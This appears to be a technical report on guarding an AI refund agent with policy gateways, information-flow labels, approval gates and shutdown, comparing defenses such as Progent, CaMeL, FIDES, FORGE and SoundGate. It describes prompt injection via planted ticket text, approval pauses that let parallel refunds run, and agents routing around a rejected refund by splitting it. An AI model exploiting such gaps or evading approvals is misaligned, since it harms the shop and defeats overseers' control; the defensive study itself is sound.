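The shop should also turn off requests from tool servers to the harness if it doesn't use them. MCP's elicitation forms depend on these requests, so a shop that uses these forms to get confirmation will have to leave the requests on and decide which servers may send them.

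To test the result, the team can switch off the gateway on a test account and try all four actions. Every one should fail. The drawback of failing closed is that a gateway outage in production would stop the agent from answering any tickets. For refunds, a delay is better than an unchecked payment. The shop might let the agent keep reading tickets during an outage, as long as the exception doesn't give it unchecked access to anything else.

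The team should then run a small version of guardscope's comparison, using the payment company's records instead of the kernel's. Each refund the payment company attributes to the agent's key should match an approval in the gateway's log. If a refund has no matching approval, either the agent can still bypass the gateway or someone else is using the key.

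## Writing rules that a policy check can apply

A gateway that receives every refund call can't protect the shop until someone specifies which refunds it should refuse. For example, the shop might let the agent issue a refund only if the amount is $100 or less, the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, and the day's refunds stay within $2,000.

### The refund rule in Rego

A developer could put these conditions in the refund function's own code. A policy language keeps them in a separate file, which staff can review and test without touching the agent. AWS uses Cedar for this. The prototypes in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* use Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. In Rego, the shop's rule looks like this:

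```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "issue_refund"
  input.args.amount_usd > 0
  input.args.amount_usd <= 100
  input.order.customer_id == input.ticket.customer_id
  input.refunded_today_usd + input.args.amount_usd <= 2000
}
```

Every line inside the braces must hold. If one fails or refers to a missing field, `allow` stays false. The rule checks that the amount is positive because a refund of minus $500 would otherwise pass.

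For the broken lamp, the gateway gives the engine this input:

```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "args": { "order_id": "4417", "amount_usd": 80 },
  "order": { "customer_id": "c-201" },
  "ticket": { "customer_id": "c-201" },
  "refunded_today_usd": 1840
}
```

Later, on the same ticket, the model requests a $60 refund on order 5120, which belongs to someone else.

| Condition | $80 on order 4417 | $60 on order 5120 |
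|---|---|---|
| Amount above $0 and at most $100 | Holds | Holds |
| Order and ticket have the same customer | c-201 and c-201: holds | c-388 and c-201: fails |
| Day's total at most $2,000 | 1,840 + 80 = 1,920: holds | 1,920 + 60 = 1,980: holds |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The model supplied only the tool name and the two arguments. The gateway has to get everything else from the shop's databases, never from the text of the ticket. The rule also has to handle missing data, because Rego treats two null values as equal, so an order with a null customer would match a ticket with a null customer.

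The engine also keeps no running total. If $1,920 has already been refunded and two $80 calls arrive together, both would pass because each alone would bring the total to exactly $2,000. The gateway has to reserve the first $80 before it evaluates the second call.

### What the rule can't determine

The customer with the broken lamp also bought an $85 rug, under order 4390, and has no complaint about it. A call to refund the rug meets all three conditions. The model may have picked the wrong row from a list of orders or taken the number from a planted paragraph. The call is identical in both cases because it contains the order number but not where the model got it.

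A rule on single calls also misses leaks that need two permitted actions. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. The agent is allowed to read Alex's inbox and reply to Alex's colleagues, so it could give Marco the figures without any attacker being involved.

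### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control is an older technique that addresses both problems by attaching labels to data. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. For readers, that means the people who may read both:

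{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may receive what it writes, so the check stops the reply to Marco or asks Alex about it. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, Marco would be in both sets and the check would allow the reply.

Labels become much less useful once data passes through a language model. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor whose rules are in Datalog, a database language that handles chains of dependence well. A first attempt at protecting refunds with such rules might be:

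```
FromTicket(e) :- TicketText(e).
FromTicket(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromTicket(d).
Deny(a) :- IssueRefund(a), FromTicket(a).
```

The first line marks the ticket's text. The second marks anything that depends, directly or indirectly, on something already marked. The third refuses a marked refund. Since the model reads the ticket first, these lines refuse every refund. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Nobody can yet reliably tell which passages influenced a model's output, so a cautious tracker has to assume they all did.

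Label checks severely limit an agent's ordinary work. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) added them to a conventional agent running on GPT-4o. With no attack under way, the share of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

Their own system, FIDES, avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It would process the lamp ticket roughly like this:

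1. FIDES stores the customer's message in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The order number from the shop's own records stays visible.
2. The main model sends the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and asks whether the message reports a damaged item.
3. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no.
4. The main model reads the answer and requests the refund, using the order number from the shop's records.

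If the answer is restricted to yes or no, a planted paragraph might change it but can't supply a different order or amount. Costa and colleagues describe this restriction but left it out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

This design usually requires rebuilding the agent, because a conventional agent's loop and instructions assume that the model reads every result. Costa and colleagues wrote new instructions with examples of how to use variables, and GPT-4o still confused variable names in some tasks. Even with every policy check switched off, FIDES completed only 65.0% of the banking tasks. Much of the drop in completed tasks therefore came from the new way of planning rather than from refusals.

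Microsoft has since reduced the rebuilding required. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. Developers add a configuration object, and software around the tool calls tracks the labels and hides untrusted results by default. But the framework treats the output of any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so if nobody labels the shop's ticket reader, every customer's text counts as trusted. If the developer labels it but turns off the hiding, the first ticket makes the rest of the run untrusted, and a refund tool that rejects untrusted input could not run after that.

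Labeling existing MCP tools takes work on each one. For Microsoft's experimental gateway, someone has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and choose or write a policy.

FORGE tracks where information comes from without changing the agent's loop. It uses hooks in the framework to record messages, tool calls and results, and what each one depended on. To avoid refusing everything, it has finer rules about individual arguments. For example, after the agent has read untrusted text, it may still send an email if the address appears in the user's request or in a record the company maintains.

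Sometimes a value's origin isn't enough to tell whether it is the right one. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the identifiers of the right file and the wrong files all come from the same listing. FORGE therefore works out which file is largest and compares the result with the model's choice.

The shop can borrow that idea without tracking anything. If customers choose an order from their account page when they open a ticket, one more line in the Rego rule settles the case of the rug:

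```rego
input.args.order_id == input.ticket.order_id
```

A refund on order 4390 now fails regardless of where the model got the order number. This check works for values that can be compared with a single correct value in a database. An email has no single correct wording to compare against, so the shop still needs tracking or fixed templates to keep one customer's address out of a message to another.

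### Four designs compared

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the plain Rego rule. It checks each tool call against rules on the tool's name and the call's arguments. Rules that forbid a call take effect before rules that allow one, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any outside data can influence the plan. A custom interpreter runs the program and checks, at every tool call, where each value came from and who may read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python, such as exceptions, make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

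All the results below are from AgentDojo. The CaMeL figures are as Narisetty and colleagues report them.

| Design | Mechanism | Model | Security result | Reported cost | Rebuild needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rules on tool names and arguments | GPT-4o | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little or no loss of completed tasks | No |
| CaMeL | Custom interpreter that tracks each value's source and readers | o3 | No successful injections within its threat model | 77% of tasks solved under attack, against 84% undefended; about 2.8 times the input tokens | Yes |
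| FIDES | Labels, hidden variables and a quarantined model | GPT-4o | No injection that broke the policy succeeded | About 50% of tasks completed without attacks, against 84% for an unprotected agent (average of four domains) | A new planner, or Microsoft's experimental add-on |
| FORGE | Datalog rules over a record of events | GPT-4o | Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | 62.5% of tasks completed without attacks, against 83.7%; average run 7.7 seconds, against 5.9 | No, but it needs hooks in the framework |

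The designs can't be ranked from the table because their tests differ too much. Three of the four used GPT-4o, yet attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 39.9% of the time in Progent's test and 25.2% in FORGE's. The 14.1% in the table is for an agent that already had a simple defense, a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The models are also old, and a rule layer has fewer successful attacks to prevent on a more robust model. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time, though a rule layer still reduced that to 0.5%.

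Palumbo and colleagues also compared their rules with those of FIDES. The agent completed 62.5% of tasks under their rules but only 33.2% under the FIDES rules. The comparison is fair to the two sets of rules but not to the two systems, because FORGE does not change the agent's loop, so the test applied the FIDES rules without the hidden variables that make them workable.

A more serious problem for the shop is that these tests are built on the assumption that the user is trustworthy, and they cover attacks in the data the agent reads. The support agent's user may be the customer who wants the money. If a developer sends customer messages through the channel that a design reserves for trusted requests, the customer can write the agent's instructions.

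### An independent retest of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues reran Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Over three runs, the average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. Under an attack adapted to the defense, the rate was 2.6%.

Another team got a large reduction on a different model, which is encouraging. But the lower figure for the adapted attack doesn't show that Progent resists determined attackers, because that attack may have been weaker. The team wrote it by hand, tried only one design, and didn't use automated optimization, which has broken many defenses that looked strong against fixed attacks.

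The test was also small, with eight user tasks in each of three domains. In one domain, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the averages depend on the other two.

Progent reduced performance much more than in the original paper. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent. This may be partly because the same small model also wrote Progent's rules, while Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write them. A team that plans to use a small model to save money should measure both effects first.

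### Turning company policy into rules

The shop probably already has a refund policy, written as a few pages for employees. One sentence might be "Be generous with loyal customers when a delay was our fault." An employee can apply that, but a rule for a policy engine has to specify how many orders make a customer loyal, which delivery codes count as the shop's fault, and how many dollars count as generous. The developer who writes the rule can't answer these questions alone, and the managers who can may disagree with each other.

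*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why nobody can fully verify a translation from prose into formal rules. The two would have to give the same decision in every situation the agent could reach, but ambiguous prose doesn't always give a single decision. Palumbo and colleagues suggest two more modest checks. Every relevant requirement in the prose should have at least one rule, and every rule should have a requirement that justifies it.

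They tried this on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with long written policies for an airline and an online retailer. Each policy became several dozen Datalog rules. For example, the retail rules require refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, and they reject a cancellation unless the customer has stated or confirmed an accepted reason.

With the rules enforced, average task success across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. FORGE blocked at least one action in 131 of the 1,368 retail trials. The agent still finished the task in 108 of those 131, often because the refusal included a reason the agent could act on. Average running time rose by less than 7%.

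These results are more relevant to the shop than AgentDojo's, and they suggest that precise rules can help an agent by catching its mistakes. They also show how translating a written policy into formal rules can go wrong. Both written policies tell the agent to make one tool call at a time, but the formal rules left this out, and about a third of the airline agents' tool-calling turns broke that instruction. The airline rules also accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation, so a "yes" to one change could authorize another.

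Rules do more harm when the task is to act on outside text. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design. Narisetty and colleagues consider this kind of task the deepest open problem in the field, and answering tickets is largely the same kind of work. The usual remedy is to ask a person for approval, but someone who is asked too often may start approving everything.

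Rules are harder to write for an agent already in service. Its tools may not supply the facts a rule needs, such as a ticket's customer number. Staff and customers have also come to depend on unwritten exceptions. For example, the model may have spent a year approving goodwill refunds requested three days after the deadline, which a policy check will reject as soon as it enforces that deadline.

The shop can run last month's refunds through the new rule before enforcing it. Each refusal means either that the rule lacks an exception or that the old refund was a mistake, and someone who knows the business has to decide which. A ticket that closed successfully may still have broken the policy. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials still got full marks on the benchmark.

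### Letting a model write or judge the rules

South suggested having a model translate each request into a formal policy, and Shi and colleagues do this in Progent. The model writes an initial set of rules, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that this makes the protection as unpredictable as the agent. A second model that judges each action has the same weakness, because adversarial text can fool it too.

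Progent checks each change to the rules with a solver, a program that determines whether any tool call could satisfy the new rules but not the old ones. If no call could, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically; otherwise it needs approval. If a planted paragraph led the model to propose refunds of up to $900, the solver would flag the proposal however reasonable it sounded. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

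This answers part of the objection, because the model can't add permissions without approval. But the protection still depends on the approver and the initial rules. The headline result of 1.0% came from a setup that approved every expansion automatically, and human review brought it to zero. The solver also can't determine whether a permission is sensible. Narrowing "email any customer" to "email this one wrong customer" counts as a reduction, so it takes effect without review. Progent derives its initial rules from a request it assumes is honest, but the shop can't assume a ticket is honest.

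The objection is weakest when a model only drafts the rules, and people review and test them before locking them. The engine then returns the same decision for the same input, so tests can find a wrong rule. Palumbo and colleagues separate writing rules from enforcing them for this reason. However, locked rules don't adapt to a new kind of task.

For the support agent, it makes sense to have people write the refund limits and let a model narrow them for each ticket. Progent supports this with fixed rules that take priority over the model's, but the shop has to write its limits as prohibitions. If a fixed rule explicitly allows an action, Progent permits it without checking the model's rules for that ticket, so a fixed rule allowing all refunds up to $100 would override any lower limit the model set.

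Some conditions need judgment, such as whether a customer's message describes a damaged lamp. The refund rule can include a model's judgment as one more condition, which can block a refund but can't override the limits. If the model wrongly rejects an honest complaint, the customer waits for an employee. False complaints that it accepts can cost the shop at most $100 per refund and $2,000 per day.

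## Making approvals, cancellations and time limits hold

The shop's rule blocks any refund above $100, but some customers are owed more than that. To let a supervisor approve larger refunds, the shop needs an approval gate, which pauses an action until a person accepts or rejects it. It also needs a way to cancel the agent's work on a ticket and a time limit for work that gets stuck. Most frameworks have features with these names.

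A supervisor who uses them will expect four things:

- While a decision is pending, nothing that depends on it takes effect.
- A rejected action never runs.
- An approved action runs no more than once, even if the harness restarts.
- After a cancellation or a deadline, nothing further takes effect.

In July 2026, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested six open-source frameworks against these expectations in *Stop Means Stop*, and none met all of them. The frameworks' developers had never formally promised to meet them. Khan inferred the expectations from feature names and documentation. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which most readers would take to mean that the whole run pauses.

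### Tests of six frameworks

Khan wrote small programs that each tested one feature without a language model. A tool in each program added a line to a log when a real tool would have sent an email or moved money. The log therefore showed whether an effect came before or after a pause, a rejection, a cancellation or a deadline. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate environments.

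| Framework and version | Did a parallel action run while an approval was pending? | Did an effect repeat on resuming? | Did an effect arrive after cancellation? | Did an effect arrive after the time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
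| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No, and it refuses to put a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | It has no approval before the action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and it reported the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks with an approval gate failed the first test. They represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. According to Khan, CrewAI asks for human input only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program.

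### How a refund gets past an approval

LangGraph runs a workflow as a series of steps, and it can run several branches at once within a step. Suppose the shop's developer designs a refund process in which, after the agent finds the order, one branch asks the supervisor for approval and another issues a $150 refund. LangGraph pauses only the branch that asked for approval, though the developer expected it to pause both. The other branch issues the refund before LangGraph returns control to the program that shows the supervisor the request, so clicking "reject" can't stop the payment.

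The refund finishes before anyone can answer, so a faster supervisor wouldn't help. In one of Khan's demonstrations, a real web request reached its destination about half a second before a scripted rejection. Changing the pause from zero to two seconds made no difference.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. LangGraph held all 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch, and all 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. The developer can therefore make the $150 refund wait for approval by moving it after the approval request.

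This fix doesn't work as well when the model chooses the actions. In a single turn, the model might request a $150 refund and an email telling the customer the money is on its way. If only the refund tool needs approval, the framework holds the refund and sends the email. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer already has an email promising $150. Khan reproduced this pattern in the OpenAI Agents SDK, which runs the tool calls from one turn in parallel.

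LangGraph deliberately lets other parallel branches keep running when one pauses for approval, according to a reply in *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on the forum of LangChain, the company behind LangGraph. When a branch fails with an error, LangGraph cancels the others, but its developers explicitly exempted approval pauses from this. The reply suggests raising an error to stop the other branches. That may stop a branch that is still running, but it can't reverse a refund that has already been issued.

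### Effects that repeat or arrive late

When a person answers an approval request, LangGraph runs the paused function again from its first line. Suppose a function refunds $80 for a broken lamp, then asks a supervisor to approve another $120 for a table the lamp scratched. Once the supervisor answers, the function starts over and refunds the $80 again. According to Khan, LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior, so a careful developer can put the first refund in a separate function that finishes before the pause. The three other designs with an approval gate saved completed work and didn't repeat it.

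Whether cancellation works depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Some Python tools regularly return control to the framework, which can cancel them at those points. An ordinary function that waits for the payment company's reply usually runs in a separate worker thread, which the framework can't interrupt. The framework reports the run as cancelled, but the thread continues and issues the refund. In LangGraph.js, even tools that regularly return control kept running after cancellation, because JavaScript provides no way to interrupt them.

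Time limits fail for the same reason, but the frameworks handle the problem differently. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns about the problem before deployment. CrewAI kept the calling program waiting past the deadline until the work had finished, and then reported a timeout. An employee who saw that message might reasonably assume that the refund had failed and issue it again by hand.

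Resuming a cancelled run can also repeat actions. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, another thread on LangChain's forum, a commenter warns against cancelling partway through a step, because LangGraph saves progress only between steps. A resumed run may therefore repeat a refund issued after the last save.

### How often models trigger the approval leak

Khan then tested four real models on LangGraph, running each 100 times on each of three tasks. The leak can occur only if the model requests the consequential action and another tool in the same turn, and Khan picked these tasks because they had led models to do this in an earlier test. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the approval was pending.

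| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 (9%) |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 |

The action ran during the pause every time a model requested the tools in parallel, because Khan's test workflow always put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. LangGraph would have held the action if the approval had come before it on the same branch. The 44% therefore measures how often GPT-4o made parallel requests on three provocative tasks. It doesn't estimate how often approvals fail in real products.

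Parallel requests of this kind were much rarer on tasks that Khan didn't write. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark on which Palumbo and colleagues tested their refund rules. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. They requested an action that would normally need approval in 71 turns, and never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in nine of its 52 turns with such an action, but Claude never did.

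The shop should worry most about tasks that require two separate effects, such as issuing a refund and telling the customer about it. Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks of this kind, including deploying software and notifying a team, and the model requested both effects in the same turn in all 500 runs. In τ-bench's own solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks require at least two changes.

An attacker can also trigger parallel requests. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund took effect during the approval pause in all 121 cases, though the workflow again ran the refund in parallel with the approval step instead of after it.

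Public bug reports provide some evidence from real use. Khan found 13 reports of failed stops in three projects' issue trackers: six about repeated work, five about parallel approvals, and two about cancellation. The five approval reports describe related faults in how LangGraph handles several pending approvals, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. The lack of such a report among the 13 doesn't show that leaks never happen, because operators may not notice a leak or may blame the tool for it.

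Khan didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These models may make parallel requests more or less often than GPT-4o, so a team should count the parallel requests in its own agent's logs.

### Whether later releases fix the leak

By July, LangGraph's maintainers had merged a partial fix for single approvals and closed three bugs involving parallel approvals. A request for a general way to hold a run with several pending approvals was still open.

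By 20 November, LangGraph had reached version 1.2.24, 17 releases after the one Khan tested, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That version's changes to how LangGraph removes messages and handles empty saved states are unrelated to approvals. It is unclear whether any release in between made parallel actions wait, or whether the other frameworks have changed.

LangChain's separate library of ready-made agent components now lets developers have an agent pause separately for each tool call that needs approval. The option was added in version 1.4.6. Version 1.4.0 came out on 1 September, according to LangChain's *Changelog* (2026). LangChain recommends separate pauses for new agents, although the library still groups approval requests by default. Separate pauses let a supervisor answer each request individually, but a tool call that needs no approval could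 still run while those requests are waiting.

The team can test its own version in an afternoon. The test needs two harmless tools that write to a log, one of which requires approval, and a scripted turn that calls both. If the other tool writes its line while the decision is pending, the approval step doesn't hold back other calls in the same turn. To test cancellation, the team can use a tool that waits ten seconds before writing its line, cancel the run after two, and check the log a minute later.

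### Three possible designs

Khan argues that if a framework runs several branches at once and an approval pauses only its own branch, the framework has only three options. It can let the other branches continue freely, in which case a refund on one of them can take effect during the pause. Its own scheduler can make actions such as refunds wait for the decision, but then it can't run them in parallel. Or a separate component can receive each action and hold it until someone decides.

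The separate component could be part of the framework, so the argument doesn't prove that anyone needs an outside product. A framework can also avoid the problem by pausing earlier. Strands Agents, which Khan didn't test, lets developers intercept a whole batch of tool calls before any of them runs.

Running actions one at a time is the best choice for the shop. The agent can still look up several orders in parallel and run only refunds and emails in sequence. This adds little delay, and the email should come after the refund anyway, because it reports the result. The agent that comes with τ-bench uses an even simpler method and keeps only the first tool call in each turn. Parallel actions are more valuable to a company whose agents update hundreds of records at once.

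The shop could also require approval for every tool call that changes something. LangGraph supports this, since LangChain documents how to handle parallel branches that pause at the same time. But the supervisor would then have to approve every email. Neither change would stop a worker thread from issuing a refund after a cancellation.

### An outside check on every action

Khan's own solution, SoundGate, is a small separate program that decides whether each action may run. The harness submits the action and performs it only if SoundGate replies "release". Each submission includes an identifier for the run, a key that identifies the action, and a flag that indicates whether the action needs approval. SoundGate checks these conditions in order:

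1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

Suppose the agent submits the $150 refund under the key "refund-4417". SoundGate holds it until the supervisor decides. If LangGraph reruns the function after an approval, SoundGate refuses the second submission. If an operator cancels the run while a worker thread is still preparing the refund, the thread keeps running, but SoundGate refuses the refund when the thread submits it.

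In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with it, no action took effect during an approval. Khan also ran 20 τ-bench retail conversations in which the program approved every change immediately. SoundGate released all 20 changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while the conversations lasted more than half a minute. A version that saves decisions to disk so they survive a crash took about 7 to 11 milliseconds in a separate load test.

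SoundGate holds only actions that a developer has marked as needing approval. An unmarked email would still go out while the refund waits, so the shop must either mark the email too or send it after the refund.

SoundGate's duplicate check also depends on the developer's choice of keys. If each attempt gets a new key, SoundGate can't detect duplicates. If two legitimate refunds on an order share a key, it blocks the second. SoundGate checks for duplicates only within one run, so if the harness restarts a ticket under a new run identifier, the customer could still be paid twice. If the harness crashes after SoundGate releases a refund but before the payment company receives it, SoundGate will block the retry, and someone will have to check the payment company's records to find out whether the customer got the money.

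A rejection also applies to only one key. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies a permission request. After a supervisor rejects a $150 refund, the model might request two $75 refunds, each small enough to need no approval. The shop can prevent this by making a rejection block all further refunds on that order until an employee lifts the block.

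To stop the agent from approving its own refunds, SoundGate can require every decision to include a code computed with a secret key, which the shop should keep out of the agent's reach. If nobody approves or rejects an action, it waits indefinitely, but the shop can run a small program that rejects it after a set time. SoundGate can't recall a payment request it has already released.

All of these guarantees depend on complete mediation, which means that every action that changes something is checked before it runs. The code that submits an action is only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to add it to every tool that changes something. If they forget one, they have to rely on the shop's network restrictions to block it.

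Khan checked the core logic with several formal verification tools and tests. One randomized test found a bug that could release the same action twice, and Khan fixed it. The proofs cover a model of the logic, not the entire program. Khan also designed both the tests of the frameworks and the product that passes them. Other researchers can rerun the tests without a language model, so the results are easier to check than most findings about agents.

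### Moving to a durable-execution engine

People often advise teams with these problems to switch to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash without repeating it. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine, with automatic retries turned off.

| Test | Result on Temporal |
|---|---|
| Resuming after an approval | The earlier effect ran only once, even after Khan shut down the program and replayed its full history |
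| Parallel action during an approval | It took effect before the decision |
| Cancellation | A tool that regularly checked in with Temporal stopped; one that didn't check in finished its work anyway |
| Time limit | The effect arrived after the deadline |

Temporal fixed the repeated refund but not the approval leak. These results don't contradict its documentation, which describes the cancellation and time-limit behavior and doesn't suggest that waiting for a decision on one branch pauses the others.

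Khan recommends such an engine for new systems. To switch its existing agent to one, the shop would have to rewrite how the agent runs, and it would still have to put the refund behind the approval or add an outside check. SoundGate worked on Temporal with the same short piece of code as on the frameworks.

### Whether people decide well at approval prompts

An approval gate that pauses every action still depends on a person to refuse the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per session was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

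Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Anthropic's usage data is consistent with these results. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

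In two smaller studies, people did better, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Some of their approvals may have been reasonable. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But 12 let it read private messages.

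In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the prompt showed 80 volunteers. The volunteers made 960 decisions about requests such as sending a file to an approved auditor. The user had allowed only summary totals, but in the unsafe version the agent had built the file from raw invoice data several steps earlier.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
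|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined result stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped but roughly doubled the time each decision took. The difference between the last two designs was too uncertain to show that the summary itself prevented mistakes. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

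People caught bad requests more often in some of the three studies than in others, partly because the share of bad requests differed. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A supervisor who reviews mostly honest refund requests is in a similar position, though refunds are easier to judge than shell commands.

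Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful about reviewing actions over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

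The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approved commands inside a sandbox. The shop can't do the same with refunds, because a payment takes effect outside the sandbox. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents' only alternative to repeated prompts is often a model that reviews actions, and that users may have little control over this model.

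People don't necessarily answer more carefully when they see fewer prompts, either. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people who reviewed every action, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, though the study didn't test this.

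The shop's refund rule should therefore check anything a program can determine, such as whether the order belongs to the customer. The supervisor should see a prompt only when a refund needs judgment. The prompt should show the amount, the customer's message, earlier refunds on the order, and any other action the agent requested in the same turn.

The shop can also use Anthropic's method to measure how well its supervisors review these requests. Every few weeks, it can add a fake refund request, with the payment disabled, that anyone who reads it should reject. If supervisors approve most of the fake requests, the shop shouldn't rely on them to catch real requests that should be rejected.

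## Shutting down an agent across an organization

Rejecting one bad refund doesn't help much if the agent keeps requesting more. Suppose a supervisor notices that the support agent has been refunding lamps that arrived intact, and the shop decides to stop the agent. An operator kills the harness, and the monitoring page shows the agent as stopped.

By then, the coordinating agent has passed a batch of tickets to a refund agent that has its own token and runs on another machine. The refund server runs an hourly job that retries failed payments. A refund request is also on its way to the payment company. Any of these can still move money after the harness is gone.

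Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a stop prove so little. Applied to the shop, their analysis looks like this:

| What the operator sees | What it proves | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The framework acknowledges a cancellation | The framework accepted the request or tried to carry it out | A sub-agent or a queued request issues a refund |
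| The process has exited | That one program has ended | The hourly job retries an old payment |
| The sign-on system has revoked a token | The sign-on system no longer accepts that token | A gateway relies on an earlier check, or another token derived from this one still works |

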